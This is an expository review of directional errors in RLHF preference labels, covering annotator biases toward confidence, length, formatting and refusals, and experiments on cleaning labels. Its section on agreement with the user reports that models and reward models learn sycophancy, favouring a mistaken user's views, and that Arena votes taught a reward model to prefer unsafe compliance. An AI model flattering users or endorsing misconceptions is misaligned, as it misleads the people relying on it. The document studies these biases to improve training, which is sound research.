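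The annotators should come from different groups, because adding people from the same groups would reduce random variation but wouldn't remove a bias that comes from their shared conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200, each group under the same conditions. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 people provide only as much independent information as about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF. The researchers also suggest looking for preferences that drift during a work session or change for many annotators at once, which requires timestamps and, ideally, annotator identities.

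Another option is to repeat questions to the same annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating items in a later session, rewording them, and changing the order of the responses. Annotators who contradict themselves may be guessing, but inconsistency isn't always harmless noise. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had only added random variation, the averages should have moved much less, unless few people rated each prompt. These checks can't catch a stable bias, because someone who always prefers the longer response is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about annotators who consistently misread the instructions.

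### Edit one feature

Asking annotators whether length influenced them is unreliable, because people often can't explain their own choices accurately. Wu had 50 participants choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One praised the "specific and accurate information" in a response they had just rejected.

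Researchers can test whether a feature biases annotators by changing that feature in a response and keeping the content the same. If annotators systematically prefer the changed version, the feature must be influencing them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In one example, they lengthened a short sentence about the benefits of exercise while adding little information. They argue that correlations in existing data aren't enough to isolate a feature's effect, because several features usually vary together.

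Changing only one feature of a response is hard. A language model asked to lengthen a response may also correct its grammar or make it sound more confident. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used a method from *RATE* (2024), in which a language model rewrites the response to add the feature, then rewrites the new version to remove it. Researchers compare the two rewritten versions, so that incidental changes from rewriting affect both. The comparison isolates the feature only to the extent that those changes are similar in both versions.

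Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around an even split is about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a 65% preference for longer versions but not a 55% one.

The human majority has been used as the standard for judging reward models, but auditing annotators requires pairs where researchers already know which response is better. Researchers could show half of the annotators the original pairs and the other half the same pairs with padding added to the worse response. If padding raises the error rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 labels for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

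An edit experiment shows that a feature can mislead annotators, but not how many labels it has corrupted in an existing dataset. That number also depends on how often the worse response has the feature, and the new annotators may not resemble the original ones. Estimating it still requires relabelling a sample of the dataset.

### When the experts share the bias

Any test that relies on expert labels can miss a bias that the experts share. If experts preferred the longer response in the same 1,000 pairs, they would confirm every wrong label in the directional dataset and report an error rate of zero. If they preferred it in only 500 of those pairs, they would report an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. They would still find a bias towards length, but a weaker one, and would mark half of the labels wrong in the pairs where they judged the longer response worse.

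Statistical methods can't recover the missing errors from the labels alone. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a reward model together with a trust value for each annotator. The value is positive for reliable annotators, near zero for those who guess, and negative for those who consistently choose the worse option. But reversing every score and every trust value leaves the method's predictions unchanged, so it can identify the reliable annotators only if they outnumber the consistently wrong ones. A single trust value per person also doesn't capture the errors of an annotator who is reliable except when the worse response is longer.

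Researchers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' preferences. They can run code, check calculations, look up facts, or insert test pairs with known answers, like the one Anthropic's researchers wrote about US presidential electors. If experts choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one, their labels are not a safe reference for measuring length bias.

The edit experiment can also test the experts, because it doesn't use their labels to define the better response. Researchers could pad the wrong answer in some of the test pairs and see whether the experts make more mistakes on those pairs. This works best for questions with checkable answers, because on other questions a preference for the longer version may be a matter of taste.

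## Which directional errors have been found?

Annotators favour many features, including confident wording, headings and lists, and agreement with the user. Such a preference is a directional error only if it produces labels that contradict a reference label or a written instruction. The evidence on confident wording comes closest to showing this. For most other features, researchers have measured annotators' preferences but not whether those preferences led to wrong labels.

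### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They collected 1,500 responses from five chat models, which summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Except for a baseline group of responses, they gave the models hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language.

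Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response and were told to check facts in Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves, and their marks serve as the expert reference. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone of the response | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, experts |
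|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, where the experts found the most. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the factual errors in cautious responses, 21% in baseline responses and 9% in assertive ones.

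The last two columns cover responses that misrepresented something in the request, such as a summary that changed what the article said. Annotators could have caught these errors by rereading the text they were given, so a lack of outside knowledge can't explain why they missed them. They also missed most of the repetition in assertive responses, marking it in 1.2% of those responses, while the experts marked it in 10.5%.

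Complex language didn't hide factual errors in the same way. The crowd marked factual errors in 4.4% of complex responses and the experts in 18.6%, compared with 5.1% and 25.0% of simple responses.

The expert sample was small, since the published percentages imply that the researchers checked only about 57 assertive and 48 cautious responses. The gap between crowd and experts was about 17 points wider for assertive responses, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive response, so they may have checked those more carefully. They acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

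The study also measured error marks and quality ratings rather than choices between two responses, but the ratings suggest how a wrong preference label could arise. Responses that one group of annotators rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. If a pair contains a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, an annotator who misses the mistake may notice little difference except tone. However, 24% of the cautious responses refused a request, compared with 3.5% at baseline, so some of the preference for assertiveness is reasonable.

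An earlier experiment in the same paper measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score. A refusal lowered it by 0.95 points on a five-point scale, while a factual error or a misstatement of the request lowered it by less than 0.4 points. Annotators may care little about facts, but it seems at least as likely that they didn't notice the errors, since one group of people gave the scores and another looked for errors.

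Hosking and colleagues found a related bias when they showed annotators responses that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators marked these responses as factually wrong more often, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts. This result doesn't depend on expert labels, because attaching a response to the wrong prompt doesn't make its claims less true.

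In a later regression on existing labels, Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF workers tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, with an effect of −14 points on the win rate. They connect this with earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. But the feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and annotators are right to reject a response that evades an easy question. The preference for firm answers also varied between datasets. Reddit users preferred definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, while PRISM participants, who often discussed contested topics, disliked definitive opinions by the same amount.

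### Three steps from labels to features

The program that finds these features works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each response into an embedding, and the program subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 numbers, of which only about four can be nonzero for a typical pair. With so few numbers available, each one tends to represent a recurring difference, such as one response refusing and the other complying. This step doesn't use the preference labels.
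2. A language model reads five pairs in which one of the numbers is large and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model uses that description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these judgments don't correlate with the original numbers.
3. A regression estimates how the feature relates to the annotators' choices.

The regression is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

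where $z$ is the feature's value for the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert $\beta$ into a change in win rate by comparing pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B has more, at the same difference in length. An effect of −31 points therefore doesn't mean that the win rate falls from 50% to 19%. If the effect is the same in both directions, a response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response wins 65.5%.

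The features seem to capture some of what annotators notice. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful, but they did not check whether the annotators had chosen the right response.

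The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. That makes sense for a study of preferences, but it excludes the pairs where errors would be easiest to confirm.

### Refusals

Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request carried a 31-point penalty on Chatbot Arena, the largest effect they found there. Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions carried a 14-point penalty, and voters still disliked it when the researchers controlled for refusals. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

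No standard that usually favours refusing in both datasets, or usually favours complying in both, can make all the labels right. Refusing wins only about 34.5% of the time on Arena, so if refusing is usually better, at least 15.5% of the labels in those pairs are wrong. If complying is usually better, some of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong instead.

A similar argument gives a minimum for the two error rates together. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the standard favours refusal, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the shares in which annotators chose it in each dataset. At least $|w_1-q|$ of the labels in the first dataset and $|w_2-q|$ in the second must be wrong, so

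$$e_1 + e_2 \geq |w_1 - w_2|$$

On Arena, $w_1$ is about 34.5%. If complying wins 43% of the time in HH-RLHF, then $w_2$ is 57%, and the two error rates add up to at least 57 − 34.5 = 22.5 percentage points.

This minimum holds only if $q$ is the same in both datasets, which it probably isn't. Some Arena refusals may have been refusals of harmless requests, where a reasonable standard would favour complying. Movva and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the pairs with the strongest refusal feature contain correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to an unsafe answer, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. They consider these labels misaligned and flipped some of them before training a reward model.

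Whether these votes are errors still depends on the standard. Rejecting responses that help with violence follows Anthropic's instructions for HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. Arena visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so someone who asks for a sexual story and votes for the model that writes it hasn't broken the arena's rules. A developer who wants the model to refuse would consider that vote wrong. No independent experts relabelled these pairs, so the main evidence that voters favoured unsafe answers is the researchers' own reading of them.

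The 43% win rate for engaging with violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF comes from a regression across the dataset, which also contains helpfulness pairs, and the feature is an imperfect measure of harmful compliance. The figure therefore doesn't show how often annotators broke their instructions. To count those cases, researchers would need to relabel harmlessness pairs in which only one response complies.

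### Formatting and length

Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate on Arena by 19 points, which corresponds to winning about 59.5% of the time. The regression controls for length, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain the increase.

That doesn't prove the formatting caused the votes. Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each feature and control only for length, so a feature's estimated effect also includes the effects of anything else that tends to come with it. For example, if better models use more headings, headings will predict votes even if voters don't care about them.

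The same researchers found that mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment, although about three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, they thought the likely explanation was that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. Annotators may have been right to reject the responses, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

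In the same dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but this preference varied more between annotators than any other. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This variation is a reason to treat the choice of format as a matter of taste rather than an error, unless the instructions specify a format.

In Hosking and colleagues' data, annotators' quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. This pattern doesn't show an error either, because longer answers can contain more useful information.

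Annotators in different datasets also disagree about tone. Flippant jokes raised the win rate in Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. The researchers had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The argument about opposite signs applies here too, but a single standard for humour makes little sense when some people come to Reddit for jokes and others want serious advice.

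### Harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators push harm ratings in one direction. As their main evidence, they report that filtering out these annotators changes 18.6% of majority verdicts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Removing them could correct a directional error if they answer carelessly, but it would make the data less representative if they hold different views.

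The researchers used several measures of inconsistency, but only one directly tests whether people repeat their answers. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a correct explanation of geocaching 89 one time and 15 another.

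These scores could reflect carelessness, or they could reflect the other responses participants saw. PRISM participants could score up to four responses to a prompt, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a better one. The 44 cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. For near-identical items, the paper reports a rate of 19.9% in its main results and 54.9% in a check that used the same similarity threshold on a much larger set of pairs.

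The claims about harm come from a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026). Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The participants rated users' requests and did not compare responses. Each person rated each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to compare ratings of different prompts.

The researchers first looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. People's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases. But in four of the pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Their breakdown implies that people rated that prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 cases, so nearly half of the apparent inconsistencies were sensible answers.

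The other three pairs had different wording but, in the researchers' view, equivalent meaning:

| Pair of equivalent prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

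In the security pair, many people rated the two versions very differently, but the differences went in both directions, so the averages barely changed. That looks like random error. In the reactor pair, the ratings shifted mostly in one direction, with the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" rated higher than the one that mentioned "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". If the prompts really are equivalent, this is a directional effect of wording, but the evidence comes from a single pair.

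### Does the filter remove carelessness or different views?

The filter that produced the 18.6% and the 13.2 points uses neither repeated items nor these seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their ratings, drawn at random}}$$

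A low ratio means that a person's ratings are more similar for prompts on the same theme than for prompts in general. The researchers treat this as a sign of stable preferences.

Suppose a theme has five prompts. One person rates them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If random sets of five ratings have a variance of 1,000 for both people, the ratio of the theme's variance to the random variance is about 0.02 for the first person and 1 for the second. The filter would remove the second person, even if both people would repeat their own ratings exactly the next day. The second person may just be better at distinguishing mild requests from dangerous ones.

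PluriHarms should contain many such differences, because its creators designed the prompts to vary in harm. A language model wrote 11 versions of each original request, from benign to clearly harmful, and the creators chose 150 prompts from across the range. The intended harm levels correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, so some of the spread within a theme is probably justified.

The ratio also seems to depend more on the theme than on the person. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between people for about 11%. One would expect this if some themes contain a wider range of harm than others.

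The more consistent half of the participants rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average. Careless answers could produce part of this gap, because someone who answers at random will average about 50, which would lower the overall average if careful people rate the prompts above 50. A real difference in strictness could also produce the gap. A strict person may rate nearly everything in a harmful theme close to 100, which leaves little room for variation, while a more permissive person uses more of the scale.

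The researchers tested whether demographic, political or psychological traits predicted the ratio and found almost no relationship. The filter therefore doesn't seem to remove a particular demographic group. This is only weak evidence that it keeps people with different views, because the measured traits also predict those views poorly. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and that more educated, male or liberal participants gave lower ones. But together, the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between them.

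The rival explanation therefore remains plausible. A better test would repeat prompts to identify careless people, then check whether they also give lower harm ratings. With the existing data, researchers could check whether people with high ratios also rated the equivalent prompts differently.

Both headline figures also overstate what the filter does. The 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. The 18.6% may come from adding the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

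Some of these changes would probably happen with any smaller group. The researchers simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can reverse the verdict. Comparing these results with those from panels drawn from random halves of the participants would show how much of the change comes from the filter.

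These results don't show which ratings are wrong. Li and colleagues told participants to use their own values and judgment, so a permissive rating isn't an error under the instructions.

### Agreement with the user

Preference labels may favour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed labels from HH-RLHF and found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

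Users are often right, so many of those labels may be correct. Sharma and colleagues also found that when the user was wrong, people sometimes preferred a convincing response that supported the misconception over a correct one. This is stronger evidence of a directional error, because the responses can be checked against facts. But it doesn't show how many HH-RLHF labels have this problem.

Shapira and colleagues later found that reward models often favour agreement with a mistaken user. This is consistent with the models having learned the bias from human labels, but it doesn't replicate the HH-RLHF analysis, because the training process or the underlying language model could have contributed to the bias.

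In related evidence from human labels, Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them. The researchers call this feature anti-sycophantic, which is a loose description because a critical response can still agree with the user, as when it lists the dangers of a diet the user already distrusts. Testing for sycophancy requires knowing what the user believes and whether it is true.

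### The evidence for each feature

The win-rate effects below are in percentage points and control for length.

| Feature | Dataset | Size | Type of evidence | Did experts confirm an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Hosking and colleagues' 1,500 responses | Crowd found at most 9% of factual errors in assertive responses and 57% in cautious ones | Experiment that varied the tone | Yes for missed errors, with the researchers as experts; not for preference labels |
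| Uncertainty or deflection | HH-RLHF | −14 | Regression | No |
| Refusing a request | Chatbot Arena | −31 | Regression, plus the researchers' reading of examples | No independent experts |
| Engaging with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 | Regression | No; the direction fits the harmlessness instructions |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Chatbot Arena | +19 | Regression | No |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 | Regression; the preference varies between annotators | No; probably taste |
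| Lower harm ratings from "inconsistent" annotators | PluriHarms | 13.2 points out of 100 | Comparison of two halves of the participants | No |
| Wording of a dangerous request | PluriHarms | 14.9 points out of 100, in one of three pairs | Comparison of prompts the researchers judged equivalent | No |
| Agreement with the user | HH-RLHF | Agreeing responses more likely to win | Regression | Not for these labels; a separate comparison used correct answers as the standard |

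## Does correcting the labels change the trained model?

Correcting a few labels can change a model a lot if the errors all favour the same thing. Random errors usually have to be very common before correcting them makes much difference. It is harder to tell whether a corrected model is better, because similar models often choose the corrections and grade the result.

### Adding errors on purpose

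Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by starting with correct labels and corrupting some of them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model generated eight responses to each prompt. The researchers grouped these into four pairs, labelled the pairs by the reward model's scores, and made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong.

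They then trained the smaller model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chat model to favour the chosen responses without a separate reward model. Finally, the large reward model compared the trained model's responses with those from before this training. A win rate of 50% would mean that the training had achieved nothing. The results were similar for TL;DR summaries and the helpful part of HH-RLHF:

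| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each extra 10 points of errors costs less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Another 10 points of errors costs 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | The trained model still wins more than half the time |
| 50% | The trained model wins less than half the time |

The steep drop at the end is expected from random errors, which multiply the difference between two preferences by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate. Raising the error rate from 0% to 10% removes a fifth of the difference, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that remains. On these results, lowering the rate of random errors from 25% to 15% would raise the win rate by less than 10 points. The models are small and old by current standards, so the exact losses may differ for newer ones.

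Reward models are similarly robust. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. The reward models' performance didn't suffer until the share of flipped labels passed a certain level, although their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped. Wu's more recent experiment with random swaps in HH-RLHF fits this pattern.

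In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a label counts as correct if it matches the large reward model's preference. If the human labels used to train that model favoured long responses, the model probably learned to favour them too, and labels with the same bias would count as correct. The experiment therefore measures the harm from added errors, not from any bias already in the human labels.

Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm without correcting any labels, by dropping pairs with similar scores. This helped when most of the errors were in those close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with uniform random flips, because clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. The filter also used the same scores that defined the correct labels, which a developer with real data wouldn't have.

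### A thousand votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, including refusals of toxic requests. Movva and colleagues tested how those votes affect a reward model. They ranked the Arena pairs by how strongly they showed the refusal feature, flipped the labels of up to 1,000 top-ranked pairs, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several responses. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 of those votes flipped, it got 46.2% right. Changes in accuracy on the other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

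A reward model trained on purely random labels would score near 25%, so the 8.9% suggests that this model had learned to prefer the wrong responses. The flips raised the score by 37 points, which shows that the votes caused much of this preference.

Flipping a thousand votes could have such a large effect because few of the other votes concern refusals. A language model detected an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of Arena pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and in 1,500 of them one response refuses an unsafe request while the other complies. If voters chose the unsafe response in 1,200 of these, a reward model will learn to score it about 1.4 points higher than the refusal. Flipping 1,000 of those votes leaves 200 for the unsafe response and 1,300 for the refusal, so the model will instead learn to score the refusal about 1.9 points higher.

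Only 1% of the labels in this example have changed, but all 1,000 are in the 1,500 pairs that involve a choice about refusing. The other 98,500 pairs can't offset them because they contain no such choice, and the flipped labels have little effect on what the model learns about mathematics. If the researchers had flipped 1,000 labels at random, only about 15 would have been in those 1,500 pairs.

It was still Movva and colleagues who judged these votes to be wrong. But the RewardBench 2 team decided separately which responses count as safe, so the experiment shows that the votes taught the reward model something both groups consider unsafe.

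The corrected model still picked the wrong response on more than half of the safety questions. A single safety score doesn't show whether it had also begun to favour refusals of harmless requests. The researchers didn't use the corrected model to train a chat model, so the effect on conversations is unknown.

The same flips changed the Arena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which expresses win rates as scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of about 66%, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Expert labels had left other rankings almost unchanged, probably because the errors there largely cancelled out. Votes against refusals always count against the models that refuse most, so they don't cancel out.

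### Cleaning a whole dataset

Yeh and colleagues corrected HH-RLHF more broadly, using the votes of their eight reward models. They flipped every label that no model agreed with, or 7.1% of the dataset. They also removed the harmless pairs whose labels only one to three models agreed with, because both responses were often bad. Based on the published shares, these pairs made up about 8% of the dataset. They kept everything else, including pairs that people might judge differently because of taste, and called the result HH-Clean.

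They then used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3 8B on HH-Clean and another on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts and rated the HH-Clean model's response better or equally good on 77. That count includes ties, so two identical models that tied on 30 prompts would each score about 65. The 23 wins for the model trained on the original data are therefore more informative.

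HH-Clean also did better with three other training methods, with its models winning or tying on 71% to 73% of prompts. Yeh and colleagues compared their procedure with ten alternatives, such as flipping the same 7.1% of labels without removing anything, and report that theirs had the highest win-or-tie rate. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so small differences between the procedures could be due to chance.

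*RLTHF* tested a simpler correction on more prompts, flipping every label that disagreed with a reward model trained on the same data. Its researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on each version of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses to about 4,000 test prompts with those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
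|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the flips | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Labels from the full *RLTHF* method | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Training on the original HH-RLHF labels barely improved the model, at least in Claude's judgment, and the flips added 4.7 points to its win rate. On TL;DR, the flips added only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. TL;DR may have had fewer labels worth changing because its labellers had clearer instructions, or about as many of the flips may have been wrong as right.

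The researchers conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, and they treat the flipped labels as the truth in their other experiments. But the labels in the last row of the table cast some doubt on that view. They came from a reward model that matched the "true" labels on only about 90% of HH-RLHF test pairs, yet they produced a better chat model than the "true" labels did. The researchers attribute this to their method filtering out noise in human labels. If so, the flipped labels still contained errors. The win rate may also depend on something other than how many labels are right.

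### Do the cleaner and the grader share a taste?

The retrained model's win rate could rise even if every flip replaced a right label with a wrong one. Suppose the reward models that choose the corrections and the model that grades the result are both biased towards long responses. The corrections will then favour long responses, and the retrained model will write longer ones, which will raise its win rate.

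This concern applies to HH-Clean because Yeh and colleagues describe their reward models as typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, and they used GPT-4o to judge the chat models. In a second test, they used a ninth reward model to score responses to the full HH-RLHF test set. Models trained on HH-Clean generally scored higher than those trained on the alternatives. This test covered more prompts but still relied on a reward model to judge the responses.

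Shared preferences may not be the whole explanation. Two of the ten alternatives used GPT-4o, the judge, to find the labels to flip or remove. If the judge had simply rewarded its own preferences, those two should have done best, but HH-Clean did better. This evidence is suggestive at most because the comparison used few prompts.

*RLTHF* used Claude as the judge because GPT models had supplied some of the labels, and also asked it to favour concise responses. But the reward model that chose which labels to flip could have learned any bias that most annotators shared, and Claude might share that bias too.

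*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* makes a related criticism of studies that select data with reward models or other language models. These studies often report better overall performance but rarely check whether each selected pair was useful. A gain could come from a few hundred good corrections even if thousands of others had no effect or did some harm.

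Yeh and colleagues also report that preference accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the original model was tested against the original test labels and the HH-Clean model against the cleaned ones.

Cleaning a test set can raise accuracy without any retraining. Suppose a model matches 72% of the original labels overall, but only 20% of the labels that cleaning would flip and 45% of those it would remove. If the test set contains these groups in the same proportions as the whole dataset, the model would match about 79% of the cleaned labels. If it still matched 72% overall, but none of the labels that would be flipped and 30% of those that would be removed, it would match about 83% after cleaning. The second case is extreme, but it shows that cleaning the test set alone could account for the whole rise.

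An independent check would test both models on the same pairs, with reference labels from people who took no part in the cleaning and didn't know which model wrote which response. Some of the questions should have checkable answers. Researchers should also report results separately for pairs where the better response is shorter, because a shared preference for longer responses would show up there.

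The check also needs a control in which researchers flip and remove the same number of pairs at random. Comparing the corrected version with this control would separate the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the effects of having fewer pairs or chance differences between training runs. Training each version several times would be better still.

### Correcting labels with an answer key

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because the same answer key can be used to correct the labels and grade the model without a reward model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used school-level word problems. A model with 2 billion parameters wrote the example answers for the initial training of a model with 7 billion, then judged which of the larger model's responses were better. The small model often made mistakes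 at both tasks.

DPO on the small model's judgments didn't help. The larger model solved 35.9% of test problems after one round and 34.1% after four. DPO did improve the model when the researchers replaced those judgments with comparisons based on the answer key. This is good evidence that correct labels can make a model better, although the wrong labels came from a small language model and not from people.

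Wrong labels also did harm indirectly, by affecting how strong the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model should be. A weaker penalty consistently worked better when the comparisons were correct. When the comparisons came from the small model, a weak penalty let the larger model learn their mistakes, and accuracy fell. A strong penalty kept it from learning those mistakes but also stopped it from unlearning the bad example answers.

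Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally didn't help with their artificial errors, and sometimes hurt. The difference may come from the kind of error. With random errors, the labels still favor the better response on average, so there is less need for a strong penalty. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the explanation.

### Training methods that expect errors

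Some training methods try to allow for wrong labels without finding them. Let $d$ be the chosen response's lead and $\ell(d) = -\log \sigma(d)$ the usual penalty for one pair. If each label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped, a method called rDPO uses this penalty instead:

$$\tilde{\ell}(d) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(d) - e\,\ell(-d)}{1-2e}$$

The term $\ell(-d)$ is the penalty for the opposite label. Subtracting some of it cancels the average effect of the flips, so with enough data the total penalty is the same as with correct labels. Developers have to supply $e$, for example from a re-annotation study.

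The correction turns an observed preference $p$ into $(p-e)/(1-2e)$. The two datasets from earlier each have 10,000 pairs and 1,000 wrong labels. In the one with random errors, the better response wins 90% of the labels, and setting $e$ to 10% turns this into the correct 100%.

In the other dataset, all the errors are in the 1,500 pairs where the longer response is worse. The longer response is labeled better in 67% of those pairs, and the same correction raises this to 71%. The correction strengthens the wrong preference because it assumes that a few random flips have weakened the majority's real preference.

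A different correction could repair this dataset without identifying which individual labels were wrong. It would use two error rates, zero for pairs where the longer response is better and two thirds for pairs where the shorter one is. But someone would first have to suspect that length affects the labels, then measure both rates with reliable experts. The method would also have to learn to distinguish the 1,500 pairs from the rest by their content.

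Ye and colleagues tried three error-tolerant methods on the mathematics problems, using the small model's judgments. IPO trains toward a fixed lead for the preferred answer over the rejected one, instead of an ever larger lead, and cDPO keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any label. The last row of the table shows their own method, iterative label refinement, which uses the same kind of judgments to decide which of the initial example answers to replace, then retrains the model from scratch.

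| Method | Accuracy after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

None of the three gained accuracy over the four rounds, and rDPO ended slightly below ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest this is because the small model's mistakes were systematic, while methods such as rDPO assume random flips. They acknowledge that the bad example answers could also be responsible. Running the same methods with an equal number of random flips would help separate the two explanations.

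### Both kinds of error at the same rate

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labelling error. One flipped labels uniformly at random. The other two made mistakes more likely when the responses were close in quality, either by choosing between them with some randomness or by adding a random amount to each response's score. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three at the same error rate, and conclude that the rate of errors matters, not the type. But none of the three favoured responses with a particular feature, such as length.

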